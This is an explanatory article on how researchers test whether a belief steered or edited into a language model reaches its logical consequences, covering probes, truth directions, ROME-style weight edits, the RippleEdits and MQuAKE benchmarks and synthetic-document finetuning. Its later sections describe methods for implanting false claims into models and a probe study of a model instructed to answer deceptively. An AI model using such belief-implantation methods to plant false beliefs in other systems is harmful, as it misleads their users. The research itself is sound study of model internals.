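# Testing Whether a Steered Belief Reaches Its Logical Consequences and Multi-Hop Questions

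## What is a steered belief, and what should follow from it?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. As it runs, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Steering means changing the activations during a run without changing the weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Researchers have steered models towards a different tone or topic, and also towards a belief. For a belief, they choose a statement, called the steered proposition, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and try to make the model treat it as true.

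A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would also conclude that it is in Italy and no longer expect to find it in Paris. To test whether a steered model does the same, researchers ask it about things the proposition implies but does not state. "Belief" is shorthand in this work. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal marking of sentences as true or false that helps determine the model's output, and they leave open whether any model has one.

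### Layers, probes and steering vectors

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of, typically, several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position. Both add their output to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the state after layer ℓ as

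h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention output + MLP output), summed over layers 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the starting vector. This running total is the residual stream, and every later component reads from it and writes to it.

An activation is therefore identified by its layer and token position. Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana". It computes that probability from the last layer's vector at the last token, "in", so anything it has retrieved about New Orleans must reach that vector to affect the prediction. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, so changing one activation can affect only computations downstream of it.

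Researchers read activations with probes. A probe is a small separate model that takes an activation as its input and tries to recover some property of the text. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum, so its weights pick out a direction in the space of activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran Meta's LLaMA-2 models on simple statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false, and recorded the activations at the end of each. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

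θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A truth direction is a direction along which a model's representations of true and false statements separate, and a model may have several. At one middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along another that was nearly perpendicular to it. The two directions lined up only in later layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports both general and domain-specific truth directions, and the domain-specific ones steered behaviour substantially better.

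Steering uses a direction to write instead of read. In its basic form the researcher computes

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The vector can be a truth direction, or it can come from a contrast between two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", took the difference between the activations and added it while the model processed "I hate you because". The continuation turned from abuse to affection. Steering is also easy to undo, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, point out: stop adding the vector and the original model is back.

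### Three operations that go by one name

"Steering a belief" can mean quite different things, depending on what the researcher changes.

Marks and Tegmark put a statement in the prompt and changed whether the model labeled it true or false. The prompt gave two Spanish vocabulary statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, then a third statement followed by "This statement is:". They added θ to the activations at the end of the third statement, at a strength that would move the average false statement to the average true one. A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant that the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true statements. With a direction from statements about cities and their negations, LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.85 for changing false to true and 0.97 for changing true to false. The statement supplies all the content, since the vector contains nothing about Spanish or Rome.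 *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies the same idea to the yes-or-no statement "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". If a direction encodes truth, removing it from the activations should change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

An intervention can replace the content of a fact without putting the proposition in the prompt. For example, a model that normally retrieves "Paris" as the Eiffel Tower's location can be made to retrieve "Rome". This example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Meng, Bau and colleagues treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They found that MLPs in the middle layers do the decisive retrieval at the subject's last token, and they changed the weights of one such MLP so that the model retrieved "Rome" for "Eiffel Tower". Because the weights change, this is knowledge editing and not steering in the strict sense.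 Researchers can also target facts through activations. Turner and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Hernandez and others that edits a model's knowledge by learning how its activation space encodes facts.

A state edit replaces a value that the model is tracking. Suppose a model is keeping a count as it follows a list of instructions, and a researcher changes its internal value from 3 to 5. If the next instruction is to add one, a model that computes from the new value will answer 6. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used a more abstract process than counting. They trained models to write down each intermediate state, then changed the internal representation of one state without changing the visible text. They knew the exact update rule, so they could determine which state should follow the edited one.

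Success with one of these operations does not imply success with the others. A vector that changes the model's judgment of a statement from FALSE to TRUE does not specify where a tower is unless the statement names a location. A vector that replaces Paris with Rome may not affect whatever the model uses to judge statements.

### What changes if the tower is in Rome

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In a test of entailment, the given statement is the premise and the one being judged is the hypothesis. Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. The negation of a statement is true exactly when the statement is false. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" contradicts "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" but is not its negation, because both would be false if the tower were in London.

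Many consequences also depend on a background fact. If the tower is in Rome, it follows that the tower is in Italy only because Rome is in Italy. A multi-hop question requires a model to combine facts in this way. To name the river that runs through the tower's city, the model must identify the city and then its river. The unstated intermediate answer is called the bridge entity. Here it is Paris or Rome, depending on where the model places the tower.

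| Question | Usual answer | Answer if the tower is in Rome | Relation to the steered proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Rome | States it directly |
| Which country is it in? | France | Italy | Entailment, given that Rome is in Italy |
| Is it in Paris? | Yes | No | Contradiction |
| Is it true that the tower is not in Rome? | Yes | No | Negation |
| Which river runs through the tower's city? | Seine | Tiber | Two hops, through the city |
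| Whose company built it? | Gustave Eiffel's | Gustave Eiffel's | None |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris | Paris | None |

Consequence queries are questions that do not state the proposition but whose right answers change with it, like the four in the middle. The last two rows matter as much, because a model that also gave a new location for the Louvre would have changed too much.

A steered belief leaves some questions open. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, it is unclear whether the Champ de Mars, the park at its foot, is there too. The rating guide in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) counts a passage that puts the park in Rome as consistent with the edit, but the steered proposition doesn't entail that the park moved. A fair test must use only consequences that follow from the proposition and agreed background facts.

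### Holding a proposition and saying a word

When a steered model is asked where the tower is and answers "Rome", it may believe the tower is in Rome, in the sense that its later computation uses that location wherever it matters. Or the intervention may only have made the word "Rome" more probable. Both would produce the same answer, so asking for the location directly can't distinguish them.

Meng and colleagues also distinguished knowing a fact from saying it, and argued that their edit had changed what the model knew. The edited model gave directions from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower as if it were in Rome, and when asked about nearby sights, it suggested places in Rome before it had mentioned the city. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested edits of this kind further, mostly on the small model GPT-2, and found that they worked much less consistently. The model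 placed the tower in Rome when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". Otherwise it behaved as if it had not been edited, and a prompt about Paris still led it to mention the tower there. The post also relays a case in which someone had moved the Louvre to Rome. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model continued with "Rome", so the edit seems to have pushed it towards the word. All of these examples are weight edits to old models, so they illustrate the failure but can't be used to estimate how often steering produces it.

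Truth directions have a similar problem. Marks and Tegmark built a vector from text unrelated to facts by contrasting passages that ended in a likely word with passages that ended in an unlikely one. Probes trained on this text were poor at telling truth from falsehood overall. Yet adding the vector to false statements about what Spanish words mean moved LLaMA-2-13B 0.70 of the way to treating them as true. They suggest this happened because truth and probability are strongly correlated across the true and false statements of this kind (0.95 in the largest LLaMA-2 model). Among the negated versions ("the Spanish word … does not mean …"), the correlation is −0.89. A vector for "probable text" and a vector for "true" could therefore give the same result on the plain statements but different results on the negations.

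Some consequence queries test a steered belief better than others. A push towards "Rome" may well also raise "Italy" and "Tiber", because the words often appear together. But it wouldn't obviously make the model answer "No" when asked whether the tower is in Paris, and it might make the model answer the question about the Louvre incorrectly.

### Why an accurate probe is not enough

Even if a probe classifies "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true from a model's activations, questions are still needed to test whether the model believes it. A probe learns whatever separates its examples, and those examples seldom differ only in truth. Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". On one set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences containing "not".

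Even a probe that passes such checks may read information that the model does not use. Marks and Tegmark compared two kinds of probe with very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements. When they steered LLaMA-2-13B along the directions that each had learned from the city statements, one moved false statements 0.77 of the way to true and the other only 0.13. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively, into thousands of component features. They ranked these features by their weight in a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the True/False answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped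 1%. The probe's output changed most when they removed the features that ranked high only on its list.

The gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what affects its output also appears with concepts other than truth. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3 14B often carried readable information about which broader category a term belongs to, but the directions that revealed it only weakly affected the model's word predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse in image models, where some activations affect the answer even though a probe recovers little information from them.

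Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask that a belief-like representation be not only accurate but also coherent across negations and rewordings, consistent in how it works across subjects, and used in producing the output. They illustrate the last standard with a consequence query. An experimenter pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, then asks the model to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If the model uses the representation, it should now make a worse choice, perhaps the newspaper.

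Testing consequences still leaves the mechanism partly open. Shih and colleagues stress that two runs can reach the same answer by different computations, and Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may act on several features at once or through unintended pathways. A varied set of consequence queries can make simpler explanations harder to defend, since it is hard to explain "Tiber", "No" and a Louvre that stays where it was as the effect of a nudge towards one word. Wrong answers also need careful interpretation, because a model that never learned which river runs through Rome will fail the river question however well the steering worked.

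## How do researchers test the consequences of an edited fact?

Most methods for testing consequences come from research on knowledge editing, such as the weight change that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. At first, researchers checked little beyond the edited fact. CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built for their edits, is typical. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses its main checks as comparisons between the probabilities of the true answer, o, and the false answer that the edit inserts, o*. The edit works if the model gives o* a higher probability than o, and it generalizes if the same holds for reworded prompts. It is specific if the model still gives o the higher probability for neighbouring subjects, such as the Louvre, for which o remains true.

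A model could pass all of these checks and still place the tower in France. In 2023 two groups published benchmarks to catch this failure. RippleEdits tests several kinds of consequence, and MQuAKE uses questions whose answers depend on a chain of facts.

### What a weight edit changes

Meng and colleagues called their method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. They treat one weight matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table that turns a key vector for the subject into a value vector carrying information about it. To move the tower, they take the key k* that "Eiffel Tower" produces, find a value v* that leads the model to output "Rome", and change the matrix to

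Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, so the lookup now returns the new value. C is computed from the keys of a sample of ordinary text and is used to limit the disturbance to other lookups. The equation sets what one matrix returns for one key and includes nothing about Italy or the Tiber, so any consequences must come from the rest of the model, which the edit does not change.

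Most of the early comparisons also include MEMIT and MEND. MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once and spreads the changes over a range of layers. MEND trains a second network to turn the weight change that ordinary training on the new fact would produce into a more targeted one.

### Six kinds of ripple effect

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) write each fact that a model knows as a triple (e, r, o) of subject, relation and object. An edit δ replaces (e, r, o) with (e, r, o*). Its ripple effect R(δ) is the set of other triples that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. They call the size of this set, |R(δ)|, the severity of the edit. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit because it would change the country the Colosseum is in, the language people speak in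 Rome and many other facts. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling would change far fewer facts.

Because a ripple effect can be very large, they test only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. They use six criteria, shown here for an edit that makes a man called Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince. The notation r∘r′ means following relation r and then r′.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | Example |
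|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Whatever follows from the rules of the relation: (e, Sibling, o*) implies (o*, Sibling, e) | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | If (o*, r′, z*), then (e, r∘r′, z*) | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | If (e′, r′, e), then (e′, r′∘r, o*) | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
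| Subject aliasing | (e′, r, o*) for every other name e′ of e | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | If r allows several objects, the earlier ones stay | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | (e, r′, z) stays if r′ does not depend on r | Prince's mother is the same |

In the Eiffel Tower example, the question about the river tests Compositionality I. A Compositionality II question would start from another subject and reach the tower as an intermediate step, such as "In which city is the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built?"

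An edit that merely made the model more likely to produce "Carminowe" could score well on Compositionality II and subject aliasing, because the right answer for both is the inserted object itself. Compositionality I is harder to pass by accident because the right answer, such as Carminowe's profession, isn't part of the edit. All the queries are phrases for the model to complete, so they don't test whether it rejects the old fact or can judge a negation.

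Deciding what follows from an edit is difficult even with explicit rules. Cohen and colleagues say that Prince's mother should stay the same after an edit that makes Carminowe his sibling. Under one of their logical rules, siblings share a mother, but that rule alone doesn't determine whether Carminowe gets Prince's mother or Prince gets Carminowe's.

### From Wikidata to test queries

Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and limited themselves to 54 relations so that they could write the rules and sentence templates by hand. They describe the benchmark as 5,000 edits, although the three subsets they list add up to 4,000:

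- 2,000 recent edits insert real facts that had entered or changed in Wikidata after July 2022, which older models would not know.
- 1,000 random edits falsify facts about subjects drawn from ten bands of popularity.
- 1,000 popular edits falsify facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the thousand most viewed in some month between 2020 and 2022.

To make a false fact, the researchers replaced the object of a true fact with the object of another fact that has the same relation. The capital of France could become London, for instance, but not a person or a year.

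They then generated the queries automatically. For each relation, they had listed the other relations that depend on it, with a rule for working out the new answer. They used these rules to generate the queries for logical generalization, and used relations outside the list for relation specificity. For Compositionality I they looked up facts about the new object, and for Compositionality II they looked up facts that have the edited subject as their object. They took the aliases from Wikidata's lists of alternative names. This produced an average of about 19 to 27 queries per edit, depending on the subset. When they checked 200 queries by hand, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

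Cohen and colleagues also tried to exclude wrong answers unrelated to propagation. They kept an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and kept a query only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit. For GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the second filter kept 29% of the queries about recent facts and 71% of those about popular subjects. For GPT-3, it kept 55% and 94%. The scores therefore approximate a propagation rate, the share of consequence queries answered as the edit requires, given that the edit succeeded and the model knew the background facts. But each model answered a different set of queries, so small differences between models mean little.

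The marking was lenient because a model could write up to 20 tokens and its answer counted as correct if they included any name for the target.

### How the editing methods scored

Cohen and colleagues tested five models released between 2019 and 2023. The weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the six criteria, even though the filters had already removed every failed edit. These averages make the methods look better than they are. On popular subjects, for example, MEMIT scored 49.6% with GPT-2 XL, but that average includes 100% for both aliases and preservation. It averaged about 24% on the other four criteria, including 6.7% on logical generalization.

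No method was best at everything. With GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three subsets, the percentages were:

| Criterion | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row may be the most worrying because the model got most of these questions wrong after the edit, even though it had answered all of them correctly before and the right answers had not changed.

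The most important comparison for steering is with a method that changes no weights. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and asked the same questions. This in-context edit beat ROME by 29 points on average with LLaMA-7B and by more than 10 with GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. With the same method, GPT-3 scored 82.8% on recent facts, 90.3% on random ones and 77.7% on popular ones. LLaMA-7B and GPT-NeoX did much better with the new fact in the prompt, so a large part of ROME's failures with them can't be due to the questions being too hard.

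Even with the edited fact in its prompt, GPT-3 scored only 31% on logical generalization for popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues examined 100 of its answers to questions of this type and found that it declined to answer in 49, with phrases such as "unknown". An in-context ceiling, the score a model reaches when the proposition is in its prompt, can thus be well below 100%, and a low score for steering is hard to interpret until someone has measured that ceiling.

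They also sorted 200 failures by type of response for each of several combinations of model and method. With ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of the failures. It declined to answer in 45%, and gave another wrong answer or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5%. So the edit often did affect the related facts, but in the wrong way. A test that only checks whether the old answer has disappeared would count many of these cases as successes.

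Results also varied with the popularity of the edited fact's subject. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more facts that depend on the edited one, which is one of several explanations for uneven ripple effects. Researchers have since used RippleEdits to score steering methods as well.

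### Questions that need a chain of facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains in *MQuAKE*. They drew sequences of two, three or four facts from Wikidata in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next, and kept only the chains for which GPT-J could recall every fact. For each chain, a language model then wrote three versions of a question that names only the first subject and asks for the last object.

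One chain of facts links the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and then to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. The researchers ask the model for the city where the employer of the film's creator is based. They then edit two facts, so that James Watt is the creator of *WALL-E* and the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing. Watt worked for the University of Glasgow, so the answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing. To reach it, the model has to combine both false facts with the true fact about Watt's employer, which it had already learned.

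The main dataset has 9,218 such cases with invented edits, and a second has 1,868 with real changes, such as a new British prime minister. For most experiments, Zhong and colleagues used 3,000 cases from the main dataset. They corrected this subset in September 2024 because some of its edits conflicted with one another, so scores from before and after the correction aren't strictly comparable. A model gets credit if it answers any one of the three versions of a question correctly.

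With GPT-J, the results in percent were:

| Method | Recalls the edited facts | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the chained question | Answers it when writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original answers) | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

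After a ROME edit, the model could state every fact in the chain in 84.6% of cases but answered the chained question in only 7.4%. The baseline for the second figure is the unedited model's 40.5% on the original questions, so most of that ability disappeared. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods "hard code" new facts instead of integrating them with the model's other knowledge.

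On the real changes, the model recalled every fact edited with ROME or MEMIT but correctly answered only 0.3% of the chained questions. Letting it write out its reasoning raised the scores to 11.3% for ROME and 4.8% for MEMIT, and from 16.0% to 38.2% for MEND. Once the model writes down an intermediate answer, it can read that answer from the text instead of carrying it internally to the next step.

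Other methods leave the model unchanged and give it the new fact as text. Zhong and colleagues' own alternative, MeLLo, keeps the edits in a separate store. The model splits the question into parts, answers each one, and checks each answer against the store. On the invented edits, MeLLo scored 38.9% with GPT-J and 52.1% with GPT-3.5. *RippleCOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and an answer. On the invented edits in MQuAKE, GPT-J answered 81.7% correctly, compared with 67.2% when the prompt used only "Imagine that" and the new fact. For Vicuna-7B, a model based on LLaMA, the examples raised the score from 20.6% to 87.3%. By default, Zhao and colleagues took their examples from MQuAKE itself, which probably helped. On RippleEdits, GPT-J scored 47.5% with their method, slightly below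 the 48.4% they report for ROME.

These gains are large enough that an in-context ceiling depends heavily on the prompt. A researcher who compares steering with a bare "Imagine that" prompt could reach a very different conclusion about steering from one who adds worked examples to the prompt.

A correct final answer can also come from faulty steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a stricter measure for methods that split a question into parts. It counts an answer only if every intermediate answer matches the correct chain. In the *WALL-E* case, the model would have to name Watt and the University of Glasgow before answering Beijing.

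### Which link was edited

He and colleagues returned to ROME and GPT-J in January 2026 to find out why chained questions fail. They used two-step questions from MQuAKE and a prompt that encouraged the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. They edited the first fact in the chain in 240 cases and the second in 359. They also varied which layer they edited.

When He and colleagues edited the first fact at layer 5, the model correctly answered 92.5% of questions about that fact and 90.8% of questions about the second fact, but only 28.3% of the two-step questions. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell to 3.3% when they edited the first fact at layer 20. When they edited the second fact instead, it rose from 3.9% at layer 5 to 10.0% at layer 20. They explain this partly by the order of computation: the model has to find the intermediate answer before it can use it, so a first fact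 edited in a late layer isn't available in time for the second step. Late edits also worked less well when the researchers reworded the direct question, which accounts for some of the drop.

To fix this, they wrote the same fact into several layers. The average score on two-step questions rose from 16.1% with a single edit at layer 5 to 31.6% with six copies. But the whole gain came from edits to the second fact, where the score reached 39.8%. The score for edits to the first fact fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

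Suppose the edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and the question asks for the country of the world's tallest building. The right answer is "Spain", the word the edit inserted. If the edit instead makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the right answer is "France", which the edit does not contain. Six copies helped only in the first kind of case, where a general push towards the inserted word would also help. Results on CounterFact are further evidence of such a push. The share of neighbouring subjects for which the model kept the true answer dropped from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its writing became repetitive. He and colleagues themselves list overfitting to the edited fact as one of ROME's failures. Some of the improvement in the average may therefore have little to do with chaining facts.

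### Implanting a belief in a larger model

These benchmarks test short facts, mostly on models that are now several years old. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a larger and newer one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and tested whether it would use an implanted claim in realistic work. They chose 24 claims in four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
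| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Events after the training data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

For each claim, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The description settles questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year. They then compared three ways of implanting the claims.

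The first was prompting. Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and the researchers kept the one that worked best.

The second was AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method that builds on MEMIT by adding a constraint to protect what the model already knows. The weight change Δ must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are activations from a large sample of other text, so the edited matrix gives the same output as before for all of that text. Slocum and colleagues used 20,000 samples from Wikipedia. Since AlphaEdit links one subject to one object at a time, they broke each description into single-sentence facts to edit.

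The third was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents set in the imagined world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and the researchers trained Llama on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They used three kinds of prompt to test how far each claim spread. For example, one of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A downstream task for this claim might be to write code for a smart oven. A question about causal implications could cover safety rules for hot equipment in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the claim. A Fermi estimate, which is a rough calculation from plausible assumptions, might involve estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, since hotter ovens could wear out sooner. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified each response as fitting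 the false claim, fitting the true one, or ambiguous, and the researchers excluded the ambiguous ones.

Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the claims in all three tests, though less so in the downstream tasks when the claim was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest, and adding more rewordings of each fact did not consistently improve the results. This was partly because AlphaEdit works best with a short subject and object close together, and many of the sentences were long. However, earlier benchmarks found similar failures for ROME and MEMIT on facts that suited those methods.

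For events after the training data ends, the unedited model already tended to favor the false versions, in which a surprising event often had not happened. An edited model's agreement with such a claim is therefore weak evidence that the edit spread.

An experiment by Slocum and colleagues separates recall from propagation. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, the documents were just paraphrases of the description. Using more prompts made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but it greatly improved scores on the tests of wider use, so two models could give the same answer to a direct question and still differ widely in how they applied the claim.

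### What the generality tests leave open

The examples published by Slocum and colleagues use the invented claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the model trained on documents built this effect into its code, while the model edited with AlphaEdit did not. The model trained on documents may have just recalled this use of the effect, because the description of the imagined world already stated that trading firms include it in their algorithms. Advice on a university's finance curriculum is a better test because the description doesn't mention teaching. There, the model trained on documents also cited the invented research as a reason to teach psychology.

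The Fermi estimates raise a different problem. The judge checks the text for specific false claims, so a response can count as using the belief even if the belief made no visible difference to the number. When asked for the yearly tuition revenue of certain graduate programmes in finance and psychology, the prompted model mentioned the invented effect and estimated $23 million, while the model edited with AlphaEdit estimated $23.4 million without mentioning it. The model trained on documents estimated about $66 million.

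Training on documents also made the model more likely to bring up a claim where it didn't belong. After training on false claims about a drug for the disease ALS, one model mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix, as in the main experiments, reduced this but did not eliminate it. Some of the apparent wide use of a belief could therefore be a habit of mentioning it. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on LessWrong, helps address this by pairing each consequence with its negation and adding unrelated true and false statements as controls. The controls also revealed side effects, such as an 8-billion-parameter model's average score for ordinary true statements falling from 0.90 to 0.70 after training on the claim that mathematics varies from place to place.

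The effects of training on documents do not always spread this far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training a model on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnosis. This changed the sentiment of the model's answers to closely related questions, but not its answers to more distant ones or its behaviour in downstream tasks. The documents were about contested social issues, unlike most of the claims that Slocum and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference.

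The good results for prompting show that a model can use a claim widely without believing it. When Slocum and colleagues told the prompted model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, it often dropped the claim. In the Kansas case, it correctly replied that voters had rejected the amendment, while the model trained on documents still gave the false version. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post by a researcher who discussed the problem with some of the same team, argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one playing the role of a believer.

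Slocum and colleagues used activation steering only for diagnosis, not to implant a claim. They worked with a much smaller model that they had already trained on the synthetic documents. When they added the average difference between its activations and the original model's back to the trained model, it wrote text resembling those documents. The experiment shows that the training left a readable trace in the activations, but not whether adding such a vector to a model that hadn't been trained on the documents would make it recommend baking at 450°F or account for the resulting wear on the oven.

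## How is a steered belief tested and scored?

The editing benchmarks supply most of what a test of steering needs, namely queries with known answers, a check of what the model knew beforehand, and a comparison with the same fact written in the prompt. An edited weight affects every token the model processes, but with steering, a researcher chooses which tokens to add the vector at and whether to remove it before the model answers. These choices strongly affect what the researcher can conclude from a correct answer.

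### The procedure

The steps below combine checks that different research groups have used. The steered proposition is again "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome".

1. Choose the proposition and write the consequence queries before steering anything. For each query, list the background facts it relies on, such as Rome being in Italy.
2. Ask the unsteered model the direct question, the consequence queries and the background facts. Drop any query whose background facts the model gets wrong.
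3. Steer the model, and record the layer, the tokens and the strength. Choose the strength using other propositions, so that the consequence queries play no part in the choice.
4. Ask the direct question again. If the model doesn't now answer "Rome", there is no direct success and nothing to propagate.
5. Ask each consequence query in a separate run under the same steering, so that the model can't read its earlier answers.
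6. Ask the same queries with the proposition in the prompt and no steering, which gives the in-context ceiling. Then ask them with a random vector of the same length as the steering vector.

Direct success is easy to achieve. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along truth vectors switched the models' True and False labels in almost all cases, except for one model, Qwen. Step 6 includes a random vector because any large disturbance can change answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models towards "yes" or "no" and found that vectors perpendicular to the intended direction also had a noticeable, though smaller, effect.

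The in-context ceiling also needs careful interpretation, because a model can use a fact from its prompt without accepting it as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model, and measured how often it acted on a fact without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions the rate was only 0.09, because the model almost always cited the prompt. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared more in its middle layers than when the prompt contained no fact. The ceiling therefore shows whether a model can work out the consequences of a proposition, which a propagation test needs, but it isn't a standard for belief.

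### A query set for the Eiffel Tower

| Type | Query | Usual answer | Answer if the tower is in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | In which city is the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Rome |
| Entailment | Is the Eiffel Tower in Italy? | No | Yes |
| Contradiction | Is the Eiffel Tower in France? | Yes | No |
| Negation | True or false: the Eiffel Tower is not in Rome. | True | False |
| Reverse question | Does Rome have an iron tower more than 300 metres tall? | No | Yes |
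| Alias | In which city is the monument nicknamed *La dame de fer*? | Paris | Rome |
| Two hops, starting from the fact | Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city? | Seine | Tiber |
| Two hops, ending at the fact | In which city is the tallest tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built? | Paris | Rome |
| Should not change | What metal is the Eiffel Tower made of? | Iron | Iron |
| Should not change | Which river runs through Paris? | Seine | Seine |
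| Should not change | Is the Statue of Liberty in Rome? | No | No |

Several of these types match the RippleEdits criteria, but negation does not. The three controls detect different kinds of damage. If the model now puts the Tiber in Paris, it has swapped one river for another instead of moving the tower. A model that puts the Statue of Liberty in Rome has probably become more likely to link landmarks with Rome.

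Two of the queries whose answers should change, the reverse question and the two-hop question that ends at the fact, contain neither the tower's name nor its nickname. If the researcher adds the vector only where a query names the tower, there is no token to steer in these two. The researcher must either steer other tokens or put a sentence about the tower earlier in the prompt and steer that.

### Queries without a settled answer

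The steered proposition does not determine where the Champ de Mars is or which city hosted the 1889 World's Fair, for which Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower, so neither question makes a good consequence query.

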